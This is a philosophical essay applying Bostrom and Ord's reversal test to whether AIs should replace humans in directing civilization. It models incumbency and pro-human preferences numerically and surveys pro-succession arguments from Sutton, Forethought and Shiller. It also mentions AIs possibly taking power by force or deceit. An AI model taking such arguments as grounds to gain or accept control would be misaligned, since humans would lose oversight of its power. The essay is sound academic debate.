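# The reversal test and whether AI successors should be held to a higher standard than humans

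## The question and the reversal test

The reversal test checks whether someone opposes a change for good reasons or mainly because it is a change. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised it in *The Reversal Test* (2006) for arguments about enhancing human beings. It also bears on whether AIs should ever take over from humans in running the world. Many people would oppose this even if they expected the AI-led future to go exactly as well as the human-led one. One simple way to test their opposition is to swap the parties and ask whether humans should replace AIs that already run an established civilization, if the prospects were just as good.

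People who would reject both replacing humans with AIs and replacing AIs with humans seem to favour whoever is already in charge, and they need to explain why that should matter. People who would reject the first swap but welcome the second favour humans regardless of who starts in charge, so status quo bias is the wrong objection to their view. Much of the disagreement about AI successors is about whether people who oppose replacing humans favour incumbents or favour humans, and whether either preference has a good defence.

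### Terms

AI succession means that AIs replace humans as the beings who mainly decide how the future goes. The term covers both human extinction and a world in which billions of people live comfortably but have no real say in where civilization is heading.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that control comes in levels. Someone can lose it over small matters and keep it over large ones. Succession concerns the top level. If AIs settle what becomes of the planet's resources, succession has happened even if humans still choose their work, meals and friends. The paper also notes that humans can lose control without AIs gaining it, because AI disrupts the systems people depend on. That might be a calamity, but it would not be succession.

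It is hard to say whether some successors, such as uploaded human minds, count as AIs. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that many people who reject AI succession still want “posthumans”, meaning transformed versions of present people, to supplant the biological species. The question here concerns the clear case, a successor that was never human.

The incumbent is the civilization in charge, and the successor is the one that would replace it. At present, humans are the incumbent and AIs are the possible successor. In the imagined reversed case, AIs are the incumbent and humans would replace them.

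Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose, on some arbitrary scale, that a human-led future has an even chance of being worth 100 or 20. Its expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. An AI-led future with a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing also has an expected value of 60. People could accept these figures and still disagree about which future to prefer, because the AI-led one is the bigger gamble.

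Under the higher bar, replacement is acceptable only if an AI successor is better in expectation than the human-led future. With the figures above, someone without a higher bar has no objection to an AI-led future worth 60, while someone who insists on a margin of 15 rejects anything under 75. Where could such a margin come from, and would the same person insist on it if AIs were the incumbents?

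### Advocates and opponents

Some people argue for succession openly. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a “worthy successor” to humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), has said that “we should not resist succession” (quoted in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*). *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, from the research group Forethought (June 2026), makes a milder case, mainly on the grounds that AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people and much better at making decisions.

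Opponents call the view handoverism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo, a critic of the view, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. The estimate is probably rough. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has rejected the view. The wider public seems to dislike it. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports that the firm Blue Rose Research polled slightly more than 2,000 Americans and found that they do not regard Silicon Valley's AI utopias as desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also opposes a handover, but thinks the only alternative that is not at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

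### Status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as “an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo”. Someone with this bias rates an option above its merits because it is already in place. But people can also have good reasons to leave things alone. For example, a tenant who stays put because moving would cost more than the nicer flat is worth isn't biased.

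Status quo bias appears in many experiments by psychologists and economists, though its causes were not fully clear when Bostrom and Ord wrote. One possible cause is the endowment effect, in which people find a thing more desirable as soon as they own it. Bostrom and Ord note that a student who has just received a mug and will not swap it for chocolate may simply have grown fond of the mug, which is not irrational. But someone making an ethical judgement about which of two states of the world is better cannot just report an attachment to one of them, although people's feelings about a change do count among its consequences.

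Omission bias may also explain some of the findings that researchers had attributed to status quo bias. People with omission bias prefer a harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from doing something, and keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing.

Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, also seems to explain a significant part of status quo bias. For example, suppose a change brings gains worth 10 and losses worth 8, an improvement of 2. Someone who counts losses double scores it as 10 − 16 = −6 and rejects it. If the change had already happened, undoing it would bring gains worth 8 and losses worth 10. The same person would score that as 8 − 20 = −12 and reject it too, so they prefer whichever state they start in. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect this pattern of refusing change in both directions.

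### Raising and lowering intelligence

"The Reversal Test" uses the example of a medically safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence, such as genetic engineering. Many writers had predicted that the results would be bad on balance. Smarter people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons, and parents might become less accepting of their children. Some critics thought that if everyone gained equally, nobody would really gain. Supporters of enhancement found these worries puzzling and suspected a bias against the new, though the critics could reply that the supporters were biased in favour of it.

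Forecasts could not settle the question, because people cannot predict the long-run consequences of such a change, and even with a perfect prediction they might not know how good those consequences would be. Both camps therefore had to rely partly on intuition. Bostrom and Ord argue that in such cases, removing a strong bias can sometimes improve a judgement more than gathering a large body of facts.

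Bostrom and Ord then reverse the question and ask whether it would be good to lower intelligence by some safe method. They expect that the great majority of people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it. Those people must then believe that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, a point from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. It is rather odd to believe this without a reason.

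The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a parameter would have bad consequences overall. We ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they say yes, they have to explain why no change to the parameter could improve matters. Without such an explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning starts from a continuous parameter, a quantity like average intelligence or lifespan that can take any value across a wide range. If we plot how good the consequences for society would be at each value, we get a curve with some hills, and the top of each hill is a local optimum. Nearly every other point lies on a slope, where a small step in one direction would improve the consequences. Because local optima are few, without some specific reason to think otherwise, it would be a coincidence if the present value were one.

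In symbols, let V(λ) be the goodness of the consequences when the parameter has the value λ. If the curve is smooth, a small change ε alters the goodness by about ε × V′(λ), where V′(λ) is the slope. Reversing the sign of ε therefore reverses the sign of the result. So if lowering λ a little makes things worse, raising it a little makes things better, unless the slope is exactly zero at today's value. Anyone who thinks both small changes would be harmful has to believe that the slope is zero there and that the curve falls on either side.

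This only shifts the burden of proof. It doesn't show that the person is mistaken, and the argument about slopes doesn't establish which direction is good. In the intelligence case, that judgment rests instead on the near-universal agreement that becoming less intelligent would be bad.

A second example, from the forum LessWrong, concerns lifespan. Someone who opposes longer lives because of overpopulation should check whether they would welcome shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord found that the US President's Council on Bioethics came very close to applying this check to itself in its report *Beyond Therapy*. The council expressed many qualms about extending the healthy human lifespan and noticed the implication that people might already live too long. It then declared that it would not favour shorter lives, denied that the present average was ideal, and soon dropped the subject. If the council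 really thought that both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it should have argued for the present one.

The philosopher Michael Sandel does better on the reversal test. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks it is good for people to stay open to what they did not choose, and he seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. He would reduce that influence, so he may well pass the test. Somebody who would welcome humans replacing AIs, but never AIs replacing humans, is in much the same position.

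### Four replies

A person who opposes change in both directions may still have a good reason. Bostrom and Ord consider four possible reasons and conclude that none works for intelligence.

- Evolutionary adaptation: natural selection may already have brought the trait to its best value, as it plausibly has with the ratio of heart size to body size. But modern life makes different demands on the mind than the savanna did, the food costs of a larger brain matter much less now, and selection favours passing on genes, which is not the same as living well.
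- Transition costs: getting to a better state may cost more than the improvement is worth, which is perhaps why the United States has not gone metric. For intelligence the costs, such as new school curricula, come once and the benefits last.
- Risk: the possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. Uncertainty also includes pleasant surprises, however. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music.
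- Person-affecting ethics: on this view, what counts is benefit to people who exist already or will exist whatever we decide, so there may be no moral reason to create better-off people in their place. Even so, existing people could gain from a more capable younger generation, and few of them would choose to become duller themselves.

Some of these replies allow a defender of the status quo to answer the test without claiming that the status quo is best. Someone who appeals to evolution is arguing that the present value is a local optimum. But someone who appeals to transition costs or risk can admit that better values probably exist and still decline to pursue them, and someone with a person-affecting view disagrees about whose good to count.

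The reversal test can still leave a disagreement unresolved, because weighing one-off costs against lasting gains takes intuition, and status quo bias can distort that intuition as easily as the original intuition. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second test.

### The double reversal test

Suppose a hazardous chemical has got into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage throughout the population. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should take it. For illustration, say average intelligence is 100, the chemical lowers it by 10 points and the therapy raises it by 10, so the average stays at 100.

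Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will slowly recover, the therapy will go on working, and the average will rise to 110. Should they keep it at 100 by pouring fresh poison into the water or having brain surgery?

The answer is obviously no. Anyone who rejects the idea has judged that it is better, all things considered, to let the average rise to 110 than to keep it at 100. The therapy would have produced the same average of 110 in a society whose water was never poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if the higher level is good in the story, it is also good without the poisoning, and that there is a strong presumption in favour of the therapy.

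The same steps work for other parameters. We first imagine that an outside factor threatens to move the parameter, and ask whether people should offset it. We then imagine that the factor fades, and ask whether they should undo the offset. If they should offset the factor and should not undo the offset later, there is a strong case for making the same change even without the outside factor.

The story depends on distinguishing two senses of "status quo". The phrase can mean the present value of the parameter, which is 100 throughout, or the default, which is whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two usually coincide, so a person can switch between them without noticing, but in this story they differ. People have to act to stay at 100 both when the poison arrives and when it fades, yet acting seems right in the first case and mad in the second. This makes it hard to keep believing that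 there was anything special about 100.

The second test also has the advantage of covering all four replies at once, so there is no need to argue about each separately. Someone who refuses to put poison back in the water has already allowed for the difficulty of adjusting to a cleverer population, the risks it might bring, and whatever existing people might lose by it.

Bostrom and Ord consider whether the poisoned society differs from the unpoisoned one in some way that matters. People in the poisoned society would have had time to get used to the idea of the therapy, but this seems too minor to decide anything. Direct enhancement might also set a precedent for further enhancement. They respond to this concern with a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, and ask at what point people should have stopped. They concede that the two cases may differ in ways unrelated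 to consequences, such as the distinction between doing something and allowing it to happen. This concession is significant because poisoning a reservoir is a vivid wrong in itself, and some of the absurdity that readers feel may come from that.

### Limits of the tests

Both tests concern only consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether there are also deontological constraints, which are rules about how one may treat others that hold even when breaking them would lead to better results. They also mostly set aside the idea that a good state of affairs is worth less if people reached it by doing wrong. This excludes a lot about AI succession, since AIs might take power by force or deceit, or without anyone's consent, and that could be wrong however well the future went afterwards. The reversal test does little to weaken objections on those grounds. But when an argument about duties relies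 on a claim about consequences, the test can still be used to check that claim.

The tests do not always favour change. Suppose a treatment would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, and being taller has no obvious benefit to offset the cost of altering them, so staying as we are seems reasonable. The double reversal test gives the same result: if people were taking growth hormone to offset some factor that reduced height, they might have good reason to stop once that factor went away. The present value can also be a genuine local optimum. If a person's welfare is exactly average, making that person either better or worse off increases inequality, so the present value is the best one as far as equality is concerned.

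The reversal test also becomes less conclusive as the proposed change grows. Suppose the best value of some parameter is 3 points above the present one, and outcomes worsen equally in both directions from there. A rise of 2 or 5 points is an improvement, but a rise of 10 is worse than no change, and a fall of 10 is worse still. Someone can therefore be right to reject both ten-point changes without being biased or claiming that the present value is optimal. Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote that a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Their argument about intelligence needed only modest enhancements, so they did not have to pursue the point. Replacing a human civilization with an AI one is about as large as changes get, and it is far from clear that any single continuous parameter connects the two.

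## Applying the test to the replacement of one civilization by another

Bostrom and Ord consider moving a parameter up or down from a single status quo. In their intelligence example, both questions start with the same population and the same average, and only the direction of the change differs. In the reversed case, the second question starts with different incumbents from those in our world, so it isn't the opposite of the first in Bostrom and Ord's sense. Starting from today, the opposite of giving AIs control would be something like giving humans even more control than they have now.

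The original test has force because it would be an unlikely coincidence if a parameter's current value were a local optimum. In the reversed case, we stipulate that the two futures are equally good, so people who refuse both swaps don't have to believe in such a coincidence. Their answers are odd because they would rather have the human-led future if humans came first and the AI-led future if AIs came first.

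In a 1991 study that Bostrom and Ord cite as evidence of status quo bias, Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo found this pattern among electricity customers in California. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other, and both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose what they already had and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper and less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. The researchers compared people who had different starting points, rather than asking anyone to consider a change and then its opposite. The reversed case is an attempt to make the same comparison in imagination.

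At least four questions could count as a reversal test for AI succession. We can imagine raising or lowering the share of control that AIs have today, making AIs the incumbents instead of humans, having no incumbent at all, or having a disaster put AIs in charge for a while.

### Raising or lowering the share of control

The version closest to the original uses the share of society's decisions that AIs make as its parameter. We ask someone who thinks a larger share would be bad whether a smaller one would be good. People who want AIs to make fewer decisions than they do now pass easily, much as Sandel does on parental influence. People who oppose a change in either direction have to explain why the present share is about right. That is hard when the share keeps growing, and anyone who held the same opinion a year ago also has to explain why the smaller share was about right then.

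The reversal test is a useful check on attitudes to the role AIs already have, but it is much less useful for judging succession. AIs do not currently decide where civilization is heading, so their share of control over its direction is roughly zero and cannot go any lower. In the earlier notation, if λ = 0 and V′(0) is negative, a small increase makes things worse and no decrease is possible, so the current value is a local optimum. An opponent of succession only has to believe that V′(0) is negative, which does not require any coincidence.

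The curve may also drop sharply at some point. Suppose that giving AIs more decisions improves matters up to a share of 40%, but that beyond this point they have enough power to take the rest whether or not humans agree. The next small step then leads to 100%. Bostrom and Ord's series of poisonings had no obvious place to stop, but increases in AI control may have one, just before humans lose the ability to stop them.

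The two senses of "status quo", the present state and the default course, also differ here, because people would have to act to keep AIs' share at today's level, and by default it would rise. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) describes a gradual route to succession in which AIs make more and more of the critical decisions because they are better at them, just as each generation takes over from the last without anyone deciding to hand over power. Even on this route, some steps would need a deliberate decision, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. But people biased towards letting things take their course might let succession happen without ever approving of it. Status quo bias could therefore favour AI successors as well as count against them.

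### Swapping the incumbents

The comparison is fairer if the reversed case has humans replacing an AI civilization on a planet where no humans had lived before. If the AIs had instead taken power from humans a century earlier, the humans who replaced them would be recovering something they had lost, and many people would support them for that reason alone. The two civilizations should also be about equally old, and the successor should treat the civilization it replaces equally well in both cases.

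We can then ask whether each swap would be acceptable if the successor's future were worth exactly as much as the incumbent's. There are four possible patterns of answers.

| AIs replace humans | Humans replace AIs | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | The person favours incumbents, and by more than they favour humans or AIs |
| Refuse | Accept | The person favours humans at least as much as they favour incumbents |
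| Accept | Refuse | The person favours AIs at least as much as they favour incumbents |
| Accept | Accept | The person is indifferent, or likes change for its own sake |

The first pattern, refusing both swaps at equal value, is the one that raises a suspicion of status quo bias. Yet it is reasonable if switching has any downside, because even the smallest downside is enough to decide between two equal futures. We therefore learn very little from the refusal until we know how much better a successor would have to be for the person to accept the swap.

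### Measuring the two preferences

In a hypothetical example, the incumbent civilization's future is worth 100, whether humans or AIs are the incumbent. Someone would accept AIs replacing humans only if the AI-led future were worth at least 160, but would accept humans replacing AIs even if the human-led future were worth only 80.

Let s be this person's incumbency premium, the extra value they demand of any successor. Let h be their human preference, the extra weight they give to a human-led future because it is human. When AIs are the possible successor, both s and h raise the bar. When humans are the possible successor, s raises it and h lowers it. So:

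100 + s + h = 160

100 + s − h = 80

Adding the two equations gives 200 + 2s = 240, so s = 20. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2h = 80, so h = 40. This person demands a margin of 60 from AIs, of which 20 comes from favouring whoever is in charge and 40 from favouring humans. Status quo bias could account for at most the first 20.

At equal value, the same person would refuse to let AIs replace humans but would welcome humans replacing AIs. If we had asked only for a yes or no, we would have put them in the second row of the table and might have concluded that they gave incumbency no weight. We would also have missed that a person with s = 20 and h = 10 has some preference for humans, because their bars are 130 and 110 and they refuse both swaps at equal value.

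The calculation assumes that s is the same in both directions, but it may not be. For example, someone might think that displaced humans would suffer and that displaced AIs would feel nothing. If s₁ is the premium when humans are the incumbent and s₂ is the premium when AIs are, the two answers give s₁ + h = 60 and s₂ − h = −20. These are two equations with three unknowns, so they have many solutions. Adding them gives s₁ + s₂ = 40, so the average premium is still 20. But h could be 40 with both premiums at 20, or 20 with a premium of 40 for human incumbents and none for AI incumbents.

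This interpretation of the numbers is also correct only if the person believes the stated values. Someone might have no incumbency premium and no preference for humans, but privately take 40 points off any estimated value of an AI-led future. They will want a stated value of 140 before they let AIs replace humans, since they read 140 as 100. In the reversed case, they read the AI incumbent's 100 as 60, so they will let humans replace it at 60. Putting 140 and 60 into the original equations gives s = 0 and h = 40. Someone who distrusts the forecasts can therefore give the same answers as someone who prefers humans, so we have to ask them which reason applies.

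### Choosing with no incumbent

One way to settle the size of h is to consider a case where there is no existing civilization to replace. Suppose a founder can start a single civilization on an empty planet, led either by humans or by AIs. If the human-led one would be worth 100, how much would the AI-led one have to be worth before the founder should choose it?

If the person in the example has a human preference of 40, they should answer 140. If they answer 120, their human preference is 20, and the equations give a premium of 40 for human incumbents and 0 for AI incumbents. This is a third position, distinct from favouring incumbents in general or humans in general. The person protects humans who are already in charge, but not AIs who are, and has only a modest preference for humans when nobody is in charge yet. They might defend this position by saying that only humans have anything to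 lose.

Experimenters use a neutral version of a choice in much the same way. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser in which people imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments: a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some people read a neutral version, with no status quo. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that the tax and commission on switching would be insignificant. An investment was much more popular when people read that the money was already there than in the neutral version, which showed how popular it was on its merits.

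The empty planet is a less trustworthy baseline than the neutral version of the great-uncle's will, because replacing a civilization displaces everyone in it, while moving money between bonds and shares displaces nobody. Imagining the planet empty therefore removes the victims of the change along with any bias towards the incumbent. If someone is indifferent between humans and AIs on the empty planet but demands 160 before AIs may replace living humans, the extra 60 may be a response to what those humans would lose. The philosopher Jacob Nebel thinks it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist.

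The person answering is human, whoever the imagined founder is, and two different motives for their preference would produce the same h. They may believe that human-led futures are better and that anyone, including an AI, ought to choose them. Or they may be loyal to their own side, in which case they should expect an AI founder to choose AIs and should not call that a mistake.

### Handing over in a disaster

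The double reversal test can also be applied to succession. Suppose a disease leaves people unable to plan or govern for several generations. A human-led future would then be worth 30 instead of 100, while a future led by AIs would be worth 100, so AIs take over. Much later the disease disappears, and a human-led future would again be worth 100. Should humans take back control?

Someone with an incumbency premium of 20 and no preference for humans would require AIs to offer at least 30 + 20 = 50 during the disease, so they would let the AIs take over. After the disease, they would require humans to offer at least 120, so they would leave the AIs in charge. Without the disease, they would have required 120 from the AIs and kept the humans. Who runs the world for the rest of history therefore depends on a temporary illness, although the two civilizations have equally good prospects.

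The person with s = 20 and h = 40 also lets the AIs take over during the disease, because they require 30 + 60 = 90 from them. Afterwards they require only 80 from humans and get 100, so humans take back control. This person ends up with human rule whether or not the disease occurs. Had the disease been milder and left a human-led future worth 60, they would have required 120 from the AIs and kept impaired humans in charge at a loss of 40. Pointing out such a large loss might make them reconsider how strongly they prefer humans.

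A person with no preference for humans would hand over to AIs to offset the disease and would not reverse the handover later. Bostrom and Ord's rule implies that this person should also support handing over in a healthy society, but that does not follow when the two futures are equally good. Suppose a change in either direction loses 5 units of value. Handing over during the disease gains 70 units and loses 5. Taking control back afterwards gains nothing and loses 5, and so does handing over in a society that was never ill. It is therefore right to keep the AIs after the disease and right not to install them without it, and someone who gives both answers need not be biased.

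Transition costs are less of a problem in the story about the poisoned water, because people adjust to being cleverer only when the poison fades. In the disease story, people adjust to AI rule during the emergency, when almost any disruption is worth accepting, and that disruption is over by the time we ask whether to undo the change. The test becomes informative again if the AI-led future is clearly better, say 110. Handing over in a healthy society would then gain 10 and lose 5 in the transition, so someone who still refused would need a reason other than transition costs.

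The disease story also lacks the absurdity that made the original persuasive, where undoing the gene therapy's effect meant pouring poison into a reservoir. If AI rule ended, people would govern themselves again, which many readers would find natural and even moving. Those who hold emergency powers are usually expected to give them back, and people may want AIs to do the same even if the AIs govern just as well.

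The story would be closer to the original if AIs assisted the sick population rather than replacing it, so that decisions became better than ever when people recovered. Hardly anyone would then switch the AIs off. But that is an argument for keeping the AIs' help while humans remain in charge.

### What transition costs can explain

The upheaval of a transition can justify refusing both swaps only if the figure for each future excludes it. Strictly, expected value covers all the consequences of a choice, including upheaval, so citing the upheaval as a further reason to refuse would count it twice. The figures used here exclude it. If the upheaval would reduce value by 5 in either direction, a person who has no other reason to favour incumbents or humans should set both bars at 105.

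The person in the first example had an incumbency premium of 20. Transition costs explain 5 of it. The remaining 15 might be status quo bias, but it might also reflect concern for those who already exist or the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Even 5 points is a high estimate of the loss from the transition. The whole future is worth 100 points on this scale, so if a civilization lasts 10,000 years and its value is spread evenly over them, 5 points amount to 500 years of value. A transition that wiped out all value for a century would lose 1 point. The longer we expect civilization to continue, the less of a large incumbency premium we can attribute to one-off losses. Permanent damage could cause a far larger loss, but it would lower the value of the successor's future, so it belongs in the estimate of that value.

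Some people will not accept that the century amounts to 1 point in 100 if everyone now alive loses their home or their life in it. They may be right, but then their objection concerns what we owe to existing people rather than transition costs in the ordinary sense, such as those of switching to the metric system.

Christian Weidemann criticised the double reversal test over transition costs in a chapter of *Size Matters* (2009), a collection on the ethics of nanotechnology that Weidemann edited with Johann Ach. Weidemann accepts that the test is sometimes useful but thinks it can confuse the issue, because whether the benefits of a change outweigh its transition costs may be the very question people need to answer in practice. This seems right about succession, since many people's worst fears concern how power would change hands, including who would control the process and what would happen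 if it went wrong halfway. Imagining that the handover has already gone smoothly doesn't address those fears.

### Changes and attempts

Many philosophers have used the reversal test to support accusations of status quo bias. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord's formulation of the test needs to be modified and that they should have been clearer about the burden of proof. Clarke also argues that they missed a way to meet this burden and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

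Bostrom and Ord's wording leaves room for confusion when we apply it to civilizations. They begin with "a proposal to change" a parameter and then consider "a change" in the opposite direction. A proposal leads to an attempt, which can fail or backfire. Suppose someone believes that a civilization run by wise AIs would be worth 150, compared with 100 for the present one, but thinks there is a 40% chance that a company or a government would capture the project for its own ends, leaving a future worth 10. The attempt has an expected value of 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 10 = 94, so they oppose it. They might oppose an attempt to replace an AI civilization with humans for the same reason. They would then reject both proposals while believing that both intended results were better than what came before.

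Bentham's Bulldog argues for a handover but takes the danger of capture seriously, and suggests requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before governments give them power. An opponent with no attachment to the status quo could still doubt that this would work. Anyone who poses the reversed case should therefore say whether they mean that the two futures would be equally good once they arrived, or that the attempts to bring them about are equally good bets.

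The burden of proof is also ambiguous. Taken literally, Bostrom and Ord's demand to explain why "our position cannot be improved" requires people to show that we are already at the best attainable point. But Bostrom and Ord also accept transition costs as an answer, so a good reason for not moving is enough. The second reading is the fair one for a change of civilization, because hardly anyone who opposes AI succession thinks that humans run the world as well as it could be run.

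Bostrom and Ord also infer that if people's considered judgements change after they take the test, status quo bias had affected their earlier ones. That doesn't follow in the reversed case, because judgements may change for other reasons. Someone who has imagined an established AI civilization, with its own history and projects, may think better of AIs and hold them to a lower standard out of sympathy or because of new information. Other people may change their second answer because they dislike looking inconsistent.

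Bostrom and Ord say that the test applies in principle to any proposed change of a continuous parameter, but replacing one civilization with another may not be such a change. They also concede that the test gives less definite verdicts on large changes, which is a serious problem for anyone who reasons from today's small AI share to complete AI control. This is less of a problem for the reversed case, which makes no claim about local optima. The size of the change makes the reversed case difficult for a different reason, because the more two civilizations differ, the harder it is to believe anyone who says their prospects are equal.

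Bostrom and Ord note that the tests sometimes seem to change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement. They speculate that people are less biased about economic change because they have had more practice in thinking about it. This suggests that the bias could be strong when people consider the replacement of one civilization by another, since nobody has had practice in thinking about that.

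### Nordmann's objections

The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann is a more hostile critic who rejects the whole style of argument. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complains that writers on human enhancement begin with an "if" about some remote technology and then treat it as a certainty that requires an ethical response. He thinks they waste scarce moral attention on futures that may never happen.

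Nordmann makes two charges against Bostrom and Ord. The first is that they offer a false dichotomy between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing cognitive enhancement. The second is that they reverse the burden of proof. People who warn about global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, but in Bostrom and Ord's argument, people who decline to prepare for an unknown future have to justify themselves, if only by showing that they are not biased. Nordmann compares this to creationists demanding that biologists provide absolute proof of evolution.

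The charge of false dichotomy is overstated, since someone can answer the test by citing transition costs without claiming that the present is optimal, and Nordmann concedes in a footnote that the charge does not apply straightforwardly to the double reversal test. But it is still a fair warning about succession, because a person who refuses both swaps may want something the question leaves out, such as humans and AIs sharing control. Bostrom and Ord suggest comparing each pair in turn when there are more than two options. If the options are humans alone, AIs alone and shared control, someone might prefer shared control to each of the other two. They should be able to say so before anyone diagnoses a bias.

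The burden of proof depends on what we are asking. If a company proposes to hand power to its AIs, the public can require the company to show first that the resulting future would be as good. Nobody has shown this, and an opponent doesn't have to accept it for the sake of argument before voting no. In the reversed case, we are asking what someone cares about, not making a proposal, so we can legitimately ask them to imagine that the two futures would be equally good. A doctor does the same when asking which of two treatments a patient would prefer if they worked equally well. The answer can show why the person objects to the handover, but not that the handover is a good idea.

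One example of speculation that Nordmann objected to was Bostrom's claim that any picture of the world in 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption. Few people would now call that claim far-fetched, so Nordmann's complaint that ethicists are wasting their time on an incredible future is much weaker for AI than it was in 2007.

His deeper objection does not depend on forecasts. He thinks Bostrom and Ord fail to understand ethical approaches that take humans' historical situation seriously. On such a view, a human being is not a collection of parameters that we can optimize one at a time, and the present, though not optimal, is the only place from which we can judge anything. Someone who agreed would find the empty planet particularly suspect, because its founder has no history and belongs to no community. They might also say that our answer about an imagined AI civilization is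 a guess about what we would think if we were not who we are. Both answers still have some value, since people can learn from comparing unfamiliar cases, but the objection suggests giving more weight to the answer about humans, whose civilization people know from the inside, than to the answer about AIs.

### Who has posed the reversed case

Few authors have asked the reversed question about AI. The clearest example comes from Bentham's Bulldog, in reply to the worry that handing power to AI is irreversible. We could equally say that keeping power in human hands is irreversible, so we should not do it until we are sure. This reversed argument would be wrong, because humans can hold power for a while and then pass it on. But Bentham's Bulldog doesn't find it obvious that this is less risky than "power in AI hands that potentially passes to humans", given that humans have sometimes locked in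 harmful institutions for a very long time. Bentham's Bulldog does swap the incumbents, but only to compare the risks of two starting points, and does not ask what we would choose if both civilizations had the same expected value.

*Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens have better technology, but humans might still defeat them with a trick, such as a microbe or a computer virus. The essay asks whether we should use it, and its author bets that even Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, would side with the humans.

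He probably would, but we can't learn why from this example. The incumbents in it are human, so s and h point the same way. To separate them, we would have to imagine a human fleet on its way to exterminate a peaceful alien civilization and ask whether the aliens should use a clever trick of their own. Many readers would surely say yes. That suggests that much of the original reaction is about self-defence against mass murder, which is a reason to resist an attack whatever one thinks of incumbents or humans.

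*a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin*, a post on LessWrong, makes an argument meant to persuade people with no special attachment to humanity. It relies on the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to last. Evolution has been improving our ancestors since life began, whereas people designed AI recently and still drive most of its progress. The post concludes that humanity is more likely to keep flourishing, while AIs that replaced it might stagnate or die out. It compares these AIs to a new kind of ant with the intelligence of a pigeon but no instinct to dig nests or care for its brood. Such ants would soon go extinct, despite being much cleverer than ordinary ants.

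The post's author never considers the reverse case, in which AIs have run a thriving civilization for a million years and humans would replace them. The AIs' record would then count in their favour, which suggests that the argument favours whoever has been in charge for a long time. The author could reply that humans would still carry billions of years of evolution in their genes, even if they had never governed anything, but then the argument favours living things with a long ancestry. Either way, it is a reason to expect a better future from one civilization than from the other, so it affects the estimates of expected value. If we stipulate that those estimates are equal, they already take the argument into account, and it cannot justify any further margin.

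## The case that the higher bar is a bias

If the expected values of two futures already include everything that makes one better than the other, it is hard to justify demanding more of one of them. People who judge impartially, giving equal weight to equally good lives whoever lives them, think nothing could justify it. They would set the human preference h at zero and allow an incumbency premium s only as large as the value actually lost in changing over.

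The idea that AIs might replace us for the better is several decades old. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a 2024 article by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, names Hans Moravec (1988) and Marvin Minsky (1994) among the authors who suggested it.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should eventually make way for artificial creatures with better lives, and that our fear of being replaced is partly selfish. He starts from two assumptions.

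The first is that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose. Such minds could fall in love, feel joy, write novels and wonder what reality is made of. Shiller admits that many people will doubt they could be conscious, and he doesn't try to settle the question. He argues briefly in a footnote that if neurons control what we do, and artificial parts can do their work, then we should be able to build creatures that act just as we do, and it would be hard to deny that they have experiences.

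The second assumption is that we could fairly easily leave out our worst traits. Evolution shaped our ancestors to survive, not to be happy. Our bodies decay, we want things we can't have, we give in to temptations against our interest, and we are often cruel to each other. Shiller thinks these faults are specific to our species rather than inherent in intelligence, so we need not pass them on.

He adds the moral principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist.

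1. Human lives are a long way from being as good as lives can be.
2. We will be able to create artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better and who use resources more efficiently.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, so whatever supports humans is not available to those creatures.
4. Making way for them would cost us comparatively little.
5. We should greatly improve future well-being when it costs us comparatively little.

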